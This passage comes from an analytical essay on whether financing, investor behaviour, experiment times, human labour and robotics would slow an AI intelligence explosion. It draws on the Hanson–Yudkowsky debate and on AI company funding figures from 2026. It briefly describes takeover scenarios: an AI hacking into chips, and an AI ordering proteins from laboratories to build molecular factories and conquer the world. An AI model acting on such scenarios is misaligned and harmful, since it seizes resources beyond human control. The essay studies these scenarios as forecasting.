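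He acknowledged that an AI in a laboratory, running on equipment it had not paid for, could spend all its time on self-improvement, but he set this possibility aside because AI laboratories had so few resources. That was reasonable in 2009, but their budgets could grow. A profit margin is also a poor measure of reinvestment, since a company normally deducts its research spending before calculating its profit. A company with a margin of 10 per cent, or none, may be spending half its income on research.

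An AI might also earn far more than Hall's accountant. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and brings in $20, every hour of its work pays for 19 more hours of computing, and the firm would run out of customers or chips long before it ran out of cash. Vinge hinted at this reply in 1998 when he asked who would be getting the economic return. The reply works for an AI that people already want to hire, but it doesn't show who would pay for the AI before then, and it depends on customers signing up quickly.

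In the 2008 debate, Hanson discussed AIs that were emulations, or software copies of scanned human brains. He argued that a firm using its own emulations for research gives up the rent other firms would have paid for them, so their labour is not free. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the debate as a guest, answered that the first firm with a cheap design would gain more by keeping and improving it, because selling it would let competitors copy it. Even if Shulman is right, the forgone rent is a real cost, but the firm doesn't have to ask an investor to cover it unless it also has bills to pay.

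### Would anyone fund UberTool?

Outside money overcomes Hall's limit only if outsiders can recognise a project worth backing. Hanson opened the debate with this problem, asking readers to imagine a venture capitalist looking at a business plan from "UberTool", a company whose tools are useful for improving one another. The company plans to spend millions on using the tools to improve one another in a rapid burst. It may sell some minor patents on the way, but it will keep the main advances to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

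With a prize like that, even a tiny chance of success would justify the investment. Hanson asked what could convince anyone that there was even a tiny chance. If the prize is worth $10 trillion, a chance of one in 100,000 is worth $100 million, and a chance of one in 100 million is worth $100,000. The investor has to tell these apart with very little history to go on, since by Hanson's count only three such bursts had ever changed the growth rate of the world economy.

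Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something "the same order of Cool" as the invention of brains, farming or industry. He would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan would not behave that way. This test may help to judge who is sincere, but it is not much help to a venture capitalist, because investors ask about cash flows and founders can easily make grand claims in a business plan. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point about grand claims when he mentioned the temptation to exaggerate.

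Hanson was thinking of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and its members dispersed. Hanson did not think more money or a few more insights would have changed the outcome much, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

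Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead of the rest of the world, and said this was because his tools helped with so little of the work. A word processor makes it easier to type a sentence but not to think of one. And if a company produces only 1 per cent of the progress it relies on, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by only half a per cent. Yudkowsky argued that an UberTool that was itself a mind would be different, because it could take over more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders do. This explains well why Engelbart failed, but it doesn't give a venture capitalist a reason to invest, because it assumes that this particular AI can do the outsiders' work, which is what the investor wants to know.

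Later in the debate Hanson compared forecasts of explosive AI growth to "hockey-stick" business plans, in which sales stay flat for a while and then shoot up. He imagined a company that has studied many models of demand and found that nearly all predict either very slow or very fast growth. The investor loses most of a million dollars if growth is slow, and the company makes billions if it is fast, so the company argues that the investment is a bargain even if the chance of fast growth is only one in a thousand. But very few million-dollar investments have ever made billions. Yudkowsky pointed to Microsoft and Google in reply, and agreed that most AI designs would fail. His examples show that hockey-stick growth is possible, but an investor still has to pick the right company.

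### What investors could be sure of getting back

The economist James Miller, another guest in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, argued that money would be no constraint, because a firm that people expect to make a long-run profit can raise all it wants on the capital markets, even if a rival is ahead of it. Shulman pointed out that lenders also have to believe that they will be repaid and that no government will seize the firm first. A company planning an intelligence explosion could promise absurdly high interest, but if it succeeded, no court could make it pay, so its creditors would have to trust it to keep its promise.

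That is a stronger objection than a shortage of cash, since it grows with the power of the system being financed. But investors might still put money in. If they thought there was a one in ten chance that a superintelligent debtor would honour its debts, they would divide the expected payoff by ten, and a large enough payoff would still attract them. They might also expect to profit earlier, from products well short of superintelligence that ordinary contract law can cover.

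Some of the money might come from people who don't expect a profit. In Miller's scenario for the first brain emulation, firms and rich individuals compete to build it at a loss, for the prestige. A group with $300 million would rent spare computing capacity rather than buy a computer, and if it needed only a thousand hours, it could use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware. Miller expected governments to spend trillions once people saw that cheap emulations were coming.

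Yudkowsky was more doubtful that money flows to wherever it would earn most. His example was Warren Buffett, whose company, Berkshire Hathaway, had beaten the economy's average return for so long that chance could not explain it. Investors could in principle have given Buffett hundreds of billions of dollars to manage, but the company grew mostly by reinvesting its own gains. Yudkowsky attributed this partly to financial advisers who did not want to look unnecessary and partly to Buffett's own preferences. Buffett might not have found enough good investments for all that money, which weakens the example, but it still shows that a record of success doesn't automatically attract all the capital it seems to justify.

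Investors' patience matters as well as their trust. Yudkowsky (2002) observed in *Incrementalism in venture capital*, a note to a venture capitalist, that a revolution must be achievable within four to six years to get venture funding. He compared this with evolution, which cannot build half an eye that becomes useful only once the rest is added. A start-up likewise needs a product it can make now, for a market that already exists. He said he knew little about venture capital, and supposed that individual investors would keep funding longer projects.

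His seed AI fits that requirement badly, since a company would have little to sell until the AI's sudden jump. An AI that improves in steps fits much better, because a company can sell each version while it builds the next. Investors may therefore influence what kind of AI gets built as much as how soon, and they favour AI that improves in steps, which gives the outside world some warning.

Slow investors can delay a takeoff only if the AI needs new money while it is under way. A three-month funding round would ruin a plan to go from human level to superintelligence in a week if the plan required twice as many chips on the third day. If the company had already bought the chips and had a few months' cash in the bank, a slow funding round wouldn't delay the plan. The financing objection is therefore stronger against a takeoff that requires several rounds of expensive hardware than against one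 that happens in software.

### If superintelligence turned out to be cheap

A company can improve its AI software using chips it already owns. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier paper from Forethought, compared the pace of AI software progress with the growth in research effort needed to sustain it, and found that the software was probably improving faster. If that continued once AIs did the research, a company could in principle go through much of a takeoff without buying anything new. But the margin may be narrow, since Tadepalli's central estimate is only just above the threshold for an explosion. Somebody would also have to have paid for the first set of chips, which could be a very large purchase.

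The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that even this would be necessary. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he defends the old idea of a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team builds a superintelligence with very little hardware. He guesses that about one consumer gaming chip would be enough both to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it at human speed. The training would take a thousandth or less of the computing power used to train language models in 2022.

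Byrnes expects the researchers to cost little too. Once the new kind of AI had done anything impressive, he thinks it would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, over about two years at most, to turn it into a superintelligence. At $500,000 per person-year, 30 person-years would cost $15 million, which one rich person could pay. Byrnes concludes that the developers would not have to keep finding new investors to pay for more computing, so they would feel little pressure to sell anything early. The first superintelligence might appear before its makers had finished testing it, in a world much like today's.

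If Byrnes is right, the financing objection fails almost completely. UberTool would not need a venture capitalist, and Hall's profit margin would not matter. But his argument depends on a learning algorithm that nobody has found. He believes that language models lack the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and will never become superintelligent, but he does not argue for this in the essay. His evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human brain, a single design compact enough for the genome to specify, which has learned farming, science and rocketry without modification.

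The brain is good evidence that general intelligence does not require a data centre, but much weaker evidence that people will find its algorithm soon or that the algorithm will run well on a gaming chip. Byrnes concedes that big breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered when finding them would be so profitable, though he points to a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had eluded mathematicians despite a million-dollar prize. Many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, and he thinks the algorithm could be like that. The comparison explains how a fairly simple idea could stay hidden for decades, but we can't use it to predict when somebody will find the algorithm.

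Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years also leaves out most of the work, because it covers only what happens once the new approach is clearly relevant. He thinks reaching that point is the hard part, and that it comes after decades of effort and billions of dollars. Until then, the approach would struggle to attract attention or make money, because language models would be better at nearly everything people pay for. Investors could hold it back during this period, although researchers who work with small models and publish freely don't need much from them.

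A superintelligence in a basement would still own nothing, and More argued that it would need money to change the world. Byrnes replies that if a human-level mind needs only one gaming chip, the world already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such minds. The AI could rent some chips with money it had earned, or hack into them and use them for free.

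## What the financing of AI companies has shown

Hanson's imaginary venture capitalist had almost no history to judge by. Investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into companies that want AI to help improve itself, so the financing objection can now be compared with what investors have done.

### Two forecasts from 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and the two then argued about it online. Christiano thought somebody would have a very powerful AI before anyone had an incredibly powerful one. Companies would already be selling the earlier AI, and investment would grow with the profits. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that AI companies want their products to be useful, so they would make any trivial change that could make a product ten times better. One company would therefore be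 unlikely to stumble on an enormous gain that everyone else had missed. Christiano told Yudkowsky that the crazy part of the opposing story was somebody spending $1 billion and then taking in $100 billion a year.

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would probably come first, but thought it might not matter. He wrote that the earlier system might not be the one that produced "the exciting result which led to a boardroom decision to go all in" and spend $100 million on scaling it up. On this view, the people who control the money commit it suddenly, after a result impresses them. He also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 per cent of Amazon's market value.

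ChatGPT fits Yudkowsky's account quite well. OpenAI released it in November 2022, using a model only somewhat better than the ones it was already selling to programmers, and it drew far more attention than any of them. Two months later Microsoft announced a new investment, reportedly worth $10 billion, or ten times what it had promised OpenAI in 2019. But the decision did not depend entirely on ChatGPT's popularity, because *The Wall Street Journal* had reported talks about new money the month before ChatGPT came out.

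Later funding fits Christiano better, because it rose alongside sales. OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. The sum Yudkowsky used as an example of going all in also turned out to be small. Anthropic had raised $124 million in its first round, four months before he wrote.

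Anthropic comes closer to Christiano's crazy case than one might expect. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It had used about $10 billion of investors' money, and its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. That is about seven dollars of yearly revenue for each dollar used, compared with a hundred in Christiano's example. Even this ratio makes Anthropic look closer to that example than it was, because customers' payments and other companies' data centres had covered much of the cost.

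The record does not test Yudkowsky's main claim, because he expected the world economy to stay on trend until an AI crossed some threshold of ability, and investment can grow steadily until then. He also imagined developers, excited by an internal result, giving the system ten times as much computing time. A company with many chips could do that in an afternoon without asking any investor. The gradual build-up that Christiano predicted has therefore made it easier to pay for the sudden step that Yudkowsky feared.

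### From venture capital to the stock market

In 2002 Yudkowsky supposed that individuals would fund projects too slow for venture capital, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, did lead Anthropic's first round. AI companies soon needed more money than most private fortunes and venture funds could supply, and technology companies with large profits from other businesses provided more of it. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic.

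These backers also sell computing power to the companies they invest in. Cape Fear Advisors reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. The arrangement lets an AI company grow without buying much equipment. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, because its partners paid for the chips and other equipment and rented it the capacity. Such equipment makes up about 80 per cent of a data centre's cost. Tully adds that Anthropic has now started to buy some chips itself, which will take far more capital.

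AI companies have since turned to debt and share sales. Anthropic borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Even the richest technology companies are looking for outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

The table shows the main recent rounds. The companies announced the 2025 rounds and Anthropic's February 2026 round. The figures for the next two come from Your AI Reference (2026), and those for OpenAI's unfinished round come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

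| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 12 months |
| OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | about 7 months |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 5 months |
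| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 3 months |
| Anthropic | November 2026 (stock market listing) | $81.3 billion | about $1.5 trillion | 6 months |

Funding rounds this far apart could not finance a three-week takeoff, but they could bring in new money several times during a two-year one. Listing on the stock market was also slow. Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft papers to the American stock market regulator on 1 June, and the shares began trading 171 days later, on 19 November. But Anthropic did not have to stop work while it waited, because it already had more than $120 billion in cash and short-term investments.

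Anthropic's listing was the largest in history. The company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The previous record was about $75 billion, set by the rocket company SpaceX in June. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) notes that American share indexes hit seven-month lows that day, so Anthropic found its buyers in a bad market.

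Anthropic's shares had fallen below $83 by 24 November (Duprey, 2026, *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*), then recovered to $91.88 on 4 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*). These swings mattered to people who had bought at the peak, but Anthropic kept the money it had raised. A lower share price hurts a company only when it wants to sell more shares or pay its staff with them.

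Anthropic is the closest thing yet to Hanson's UberTool. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Investors still bought the shares. Anthropic sells access to its models as it improves them, so investors could look at its sales. Hanson's venture capitalist had to guess at a tiny chance of an enormous prize, because UberTool planned to keep its main advances to itself.

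Investors also accepted very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives a company owned by the co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust will choose most of the directors. Ordinary shareholders can sell if they dislike what Anthropic is doing, but they cannot outvote the founders to make it slow down. If investors hold back a takeoff at Anthropic, they will probably do it by refusing to provide more money.

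### Spending that depends on belief

OpenAI still needs that money. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI therefore spent about $20.9 billion, or $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $2.50 in the second quarter. Its loss still grew by $0.8 billion.

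Reserves or new funding have to cover the difference. If the loss stayed at $10.9 billion a quarter and all of it were cash, the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March would last nearly three years. The first $11 billion of its latest round would last one quarter. These are rough estimates, since an operating loss differs from cash spent and OpenAI may spend much more in future.

Anthropic is in a stronger position. It had revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. Its adjusted margin in the first half of the year was 10 per cent, which matches Hall's guess at what an AI business could reinvest, but that was after deducting research costs. In the second quarter it spent $5.6 billion on computing, nearly half its revenue for that quarter.

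People who buy shares in a loss-making company are paying for profits they expect it to make later. The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated what would justify Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. Revenue would have to reach $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the rate in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic would also have to keep 40 to 50 per cent of that revenue after the direct costs of providing its service. PitchBook estimated that it was keeping about 44 per cent. If that share fell below 35 per cent, the company's estimated value would drop by 70 to 81 per cent.

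Most of the value could therefore disappear if costs were modestly higher than expected, and the listing priced Anthropic about 50% higher still. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put the price at about 40 times the previous year's sales and quoted an analyst who thought the price already reflected most of the planned growth. When so much of a share's price depends on results many years away, investors can change their minds about it even if nothing goes wrong in the current year.

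In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). The gap fed speculation about a bubble. Dina notes that OpenAI's revenue is also hard to compare with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts what cloud companies sell on its behalf, whereas OpenAI leaves out the partner's cut of some such sales. OpenAI then told investors that its revenue had grown by almost 50 per cent in the third quarter, which may have reassured some of them. But it is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and more surprises like the one in October would make that harder.

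Long contracts make a loss of confidence more dangerous. Anthropic has signed agreements for computing power worth $630 billion by Tully's count, or roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's. Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of the $630 billion, or $441 billion. Its customers have made no comparable commitment, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warned that slower demand would squeeze its margins. Even if Anthropic received all the proceeds of the listing, it would have only about $200 billion in hand, and the rest would have to come from customers or further funding.

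The same contracts also protect Anthropic's research from impatient investors for a while, since Anthropic can use the capacity while the payments fall due over years. If every investor lost confidence tomorrow, it could still pay for a great deal of computing from its reserves. A takeoff that lasted a year might be over before the money ran out, but one that needed ten years of rising spending would have to continue through several swings in investor confidence.

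If one AI company collapsed, the others would not necessarily stop. Google and Microsoft make large profits from other businesses, and either could hire a failed rival's staff or buy its chips. But if investors gave up on AI in general, the technology companies would probably build less too, since they also answer to shareholders and sell much of their computing power to the AI companies.

### What money cannot buy quickly

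A company can have the money for a data centre and still wait years to use it. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024, and named AI as the most important driver of the increase. Growth on that scale requires power companies to build new plants and lines, and manufacturers to make more chips and electrical equipment. A data centre cannot run its chips without a grid connection or its own power plant.

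The agency's projection implies growth of about 15 per cent a year. Computing power can grow faster, because newer chips do more with the same electricity, but it will not grow a hundredfold in a few months.

More money helps a single AI company more than it helps the industry. A company that offers twice the going price can get chips that would otherwise have gone to a rival, but if every company does this, they mostly pay more for the same chips until another factory is finished. High prices encourage suppliers to build, which eventually shortens the wait, but too late for a takeoff that has already begun. The chip supply would still be a limit if investors had unlimited patience or if an AI had its own income. It would matter less for an AI that could get much better on the chips it already had.

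### What a large training run might cost

How much new money a company needs depends partly on how much computing its next model takes to train. Suppose 10^26 operations were enough for a leading model and each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a round figure for recent hardware. Training would take about 28 million chip-hours, or 12 days on 100,000 chips. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $83 million, a little less than the bet in Yudkowsky's imaginary boardroom and about 1.5 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter.

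If training runs could stay at that size while better algorithms kept improving the models, a company might not need to raise new funding for each generation, which would weaken the financing objection.

But researchers may need thousands of experiments to learn how to do a cheap final run. If those experiments took nine times as much computing as the final run, as the estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies, they would cost about $750 million. The $83 million also excludes salaries and the cost of serving customers, whose payments support the research. A powerful model might therefore be cheap to train once somebody knew how, even if finding out had cost far more.

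So far, a shortage of capital has not stopped AI from improving. Investors have put in more money at each stage, including for a plan that depends on self-improvement. Capital has had more effect on scale, since it determines how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many copies of its models it can offer to customers. It also affects timing, because companies must order chips and power years before they can use them. Investors could delay superintelligence by years if they lost confidence while AI companies still needed several more generations of hardware. If the remaining steps were mostly software improvements, investors might withdraw too late to make much difference.

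## Waiting for people to do physical work and run experiments

An AI with plenty of money could order equipment and hire technicians, but it would still need people to do physical work such as unpacking the equipment, and money would not make cells grow faster. More raised both problems with his example of a fast mind. He thought that even millions of such minds working together on science would bring swift improvement rather than a sudden break.

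In the comment that opens Hanson's 1998 collection, Benford similarly predicted that a "resistive term", like friction in an equation of motion, would keep any singularity from running away. His examples were failing power supplies, broken parts, and the need to protect minds that had pulled ahead from an envious humanity. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who worked through the comments on the mailing list, asked why a superintelligence could not get around such obstacles and pointed out that an interruption may be only temporary. Benford gave no way to estimate how long the delays would last.

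### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

In his essay *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly turns the wait for experiments into a general objection. He accepts that people can probably build a machine smarter than themselves, perhaps well before 2045. But he imagines one appearing on 12 February 2045 and says that "not much" happens the next day.

Kelly was responding to a scenario from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. In it, an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced devices. Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work. He calls the belief that clever enough thinking will solve a problem "thinkism".

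Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the papers do not contain the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. A computer model of a cell may run much faster than a real cell, but researchers have to check it against real cells, which still run at their normal speed. Kelly still expected a superhuman AI to speed up science and ask questions that no human would ask.

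His argument is strong when the missing fact can't be worked out from existing data. He overstates it when he writes that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn "nothing new" without a collider. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Johann Galle, in Berlin, found Neptune there on the day Le Verrier's letter arrived. Galle still needed a telescope, but the calculation let him find the planet in one evening instead of searching the whole sky.

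Kelly's examples also come from biology and physics, where the work is physical. An AI improving its own code can run most of its experiments on computers, without technicians. Those experiments still take time and chips, but slow human workers delay them only when the AI needs more machines or repairs to the ones it has. Kelly's argument is therefore stronger against a cure for ageing in 2045 than against a superintelligence in 2045.

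### A week that lasts nineteen years

To a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours, a one-week experiment lasts 7,000 days, or about 19 years. The value of that extra time depends on what the mind can do while it waits.

Suppose a project consists of 50 experiments in a row. Each takes a week, and the researchers then spend a week working out what to try next, so the project lasts 100 weeks. If the fast mind does each week of thinking in ten minutes, the project lasts 50 weeks and about eight hours. By Amdahl's law, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project only twice as fast. To do much better, the mind has to find a way to get by with fewer successive experiments.

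Better planning can sometimes shorten the wait for experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 chemicals speeds up a reaction, and that a test takes a week. Testing the chemicals one at a time would take almost ten years on average. Testing a mixture of half of them, then repeatedly halving whichever group contains the right one, would take ten weeks. Another plan also uses ten tests but takes only one week, because all the tests can run at the same time. The researcher gives each chemical a different ten-digit binary number and prepares one mixture for each digit position, containing every chemical with a 1 in that position. If a mixture speeds up the reaction, the right chemical's number has a 1 in that position, and otherwise it has a 0, so the ten results together identify the chemical.

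The trick fails if the chemicals interfere with one another or if more than one of them works. People have known it for decades, so it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. But a fast mind would have years to look for the best design before each experiment, while human researchers seldom have months.

A superintelligence could also run simulations while it waits. These help most when researchers already know the underlying laws and have enough computing power to apply them, as with the stresses in a bridge. Nobody knows enough about a living cell to simulate it with the same confidence. Kelly's point about checking models against slow reality applies here, though researchers can do some of the checking with old records. For example, they could usefully test a model of ageing by seeing whether it correctly predicts what happened to patients over the past thirty years, without waiting another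 thirty.

Finally, a superintelligence could learn more from each result. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggested that people are extremely inefficient at drawing conclusions from evidence they already have. He compared a superintelligence to a civilisation locked in a box, studying every scrap of data as if it were a coded message.

Nineteen extra years also help very little in some cases. If the next experiment depends on a surprising result from the last one, planning both in advance doesn't help. Testing whether a treatment still works after ten years takes ten years, unless earlier studies have found an early sign that predicts the outcome. Yudkowsky himself named astronomy and high-energy physics as fields where instruments limit the speed of research. He wrote that astronomers who thought twice as fast would probably be "twice as frustrated about telescope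 time". He put pure mathematics at the other extreme, since researchers there rarely have to wait for anything except their own thinking.

### More hands under better direction

An AI that needed more physical work done could hire more people, without anyone having to build anything first. If one technician needs a week to run an experiment, a thousand technicians can run a thousand experiments in that week. An AI that thinks quickly could also plan each person's day, notice mistakes as they happen and cancel work that has become pointless.

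Hiring more people helps when the experiments do not depend on one another. Yudkowsky quotes the software industry's saying that nine women can't make a baby in one month. He describes time as an economic resource that lets events happen one after another, and calls the length of such a sequence "serial causal depth". A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so whatever a brain does in a second takes no more than about a hundred successive steps. A 2013 processor could go through around 100 trillion successive steps in a day. No factory could practically take even a million successive steps to make a single product. An AI could therefore think through a very long chain of reasoning overnight, but it could not get an equally long chain of physical work done, however many people it hired.

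Yudkowsky observed that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, whereas observatories and particle accelerators schedule every minute. He took this as a sign that most laboratories have spare capacity, and that most fields are short of thinking rather than equipment.

The inference is reasonable for today's science, but it leaves room for only a modest gain. A machine that people use for 40 hours a week could run for at most 168, or 4.2 times as long. Once an AI was using the machine on nights and weekends too, thinking faster would not get any more out of it, and somebody would have to build another. Some of those extra hours are also already in use, since cultures grow and samples dry while the staff are asleep.

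### How a small delay can slow a chain reaction

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* raises the concern that fast-thinking researchers might soon be waiting for clumsy robots, because sensors and mechanical hands have improved more slowly than computers. It replies that people have had little reason to make faster hands while human thinking limited the pace of progress, and that investment would move into improving hands if they became the bottleneck. Yudkowsky then objects to his own reply, because even with unlimited investment, new hands take much longer to build than a new algorithm takes to write.

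Yudkowsky compared this delay to the delayed neutrons in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Each neutron in Fermi's reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of the fragments. Without them the average would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. Its growth therefore depended on the late neutrons, and it doubled every two minutes. He notes that it would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times faster, if the neutrons released immediately had averaged 1.0006 on their own.

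The size of the human contribution matters less than whether AI progress can keep growing without it. Suppose an AI's improvements to its own software can't quite sustain themselves alone, but can with new chips and experimental data. Progress would then move at roughly the speed of the people who make the chips and collect the data, even if they contributed very little of it. If the software improvements could sustain themselves without any help, slow human work would not stop the explosion. Tadepalli's estimates of software returns are close to the threshold between these two cases, so either is possible.

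By 2013 Yudkowsky also expected less from sheer speed than he had as a teenager. He thought an AI would gain more from better algorithms and from spreading to existing computers than from waiting for a new generation of chips. He thought it would invest in chip factories only if its other improvements stalled before it found a way to do without such factories. He had believed since the 1990s that molecular manufacturing could replace them.

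### Rapid infrastructure and molecular manufacturing

In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build things by guiding individual molecules into place. Because they could also build copies of themselves, a few would be enough to start with. Given enough raw material and energy, a billionth of a gram of such machines that doubled every hour would grow to a tonne in about 50 hours. Living cells show that some kind of molecular self-copying is possible, and Yudkowsky accused sceptics of calling a technology impossible when nature already used it.

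Nanotechnology was Yudkowsky's main example of rapid infrastructure in 1998. He admitted on a mailing list that he couldn't visualise it and took Drexler's word that it would provide vast computing power. As he understood it, an AI that solved certain research problems could make the first self-copying machine with existing equipment, perhaps a standard protein synthesiser or a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can move single atoms. One such microscope was already accessible over the internet.

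From this he inferred how long the transition would take. Given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb, he thought he could create an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He relied on Drexler's assurances about the machines and gave Drexler his own about programming the computers, so the estimate combined two experts' confidence in their own fields. He knew of nobody who understood both fields well enough to work out the whole course of events. One hour would also be hardly enough time for a laboratory to make a protein and post it.

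The 2013 version of the scenario allows more time. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold, then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, which make faster processors. People still do the physical work, but they would be filling an ordinary order, so the AI would not have to persuade them. An AI can buy much of the cooperation that More thought a superintelligence would need in this way.

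How long the plan takes depends mostly on how often it fails. If the AI had to see each batch of proteins before designing the next, at three days per batch, ten batches would take 30 days and a hundred would take 300. Yudkowsky expected many failed attempts and waits that would feel long to the AI but look short to people. He imagined an AI that had conquered the world in four days complaining that it had waited 20,000 subjective years for its proteins. To experience that much time in four days, the AI would have to think at least 1.8 million times faster than a person. At 1,000 times human speed, four days would feel like 11 years.

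Yudkowsky wrote that if protein structure prediction could be solved "as a purely cognitive problem", molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon. Part of that premise came true in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Researchers now also use AI to design new proteins, but nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory.

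This counts against the idea that protein folding was the main obstacle. Predicting the shape of one protein is much easier than designing a machine with many moving parts that works reliably among jostling water molecules. The same evidence is weaker when applied to a superintelligence, since none has tried. AlphaFold also depended on experiments, because it learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. Kelly could point to those decades of experiments, and Yudkowsky could reply that the data already existed and only a better algorithm was missing.

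It is disputed whether Drexler's machines are possible. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical fingers would be too thick and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that his design guided reactive molecules and needed no such fingers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another paper from Forethought, still includes nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring. But nobody has shown that these machines work, so they are a weak basis for ruling out a long wait for human labour.

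### What robots can do in 2026

Ordinary robots require no new physics. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling them, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, including moving liquids with a pipette, a basic skill in biology laboratories. Depending on the type of task, its success rate was 30 to 100 per cent higher than the earlier model's, and it worked 20 to 30 per cent faster.

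The most realistic trial took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and put them into trays in the order the line needed them. One AI model kept track of the job and another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the robot could replace a worker.

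A 4 per cent failure rate matters more in a long job. If each step succeeded 96 per cent of the time and the failures were independent, a 20-step job would finish without a mistake only 44 per cent of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes can try again, which takes time but may save the job. The robot is much less reliable at some other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts, took a hanging mug down and put it on a table in 75 per cent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent. The earlier model managed 0, 29 and 0 per cent.

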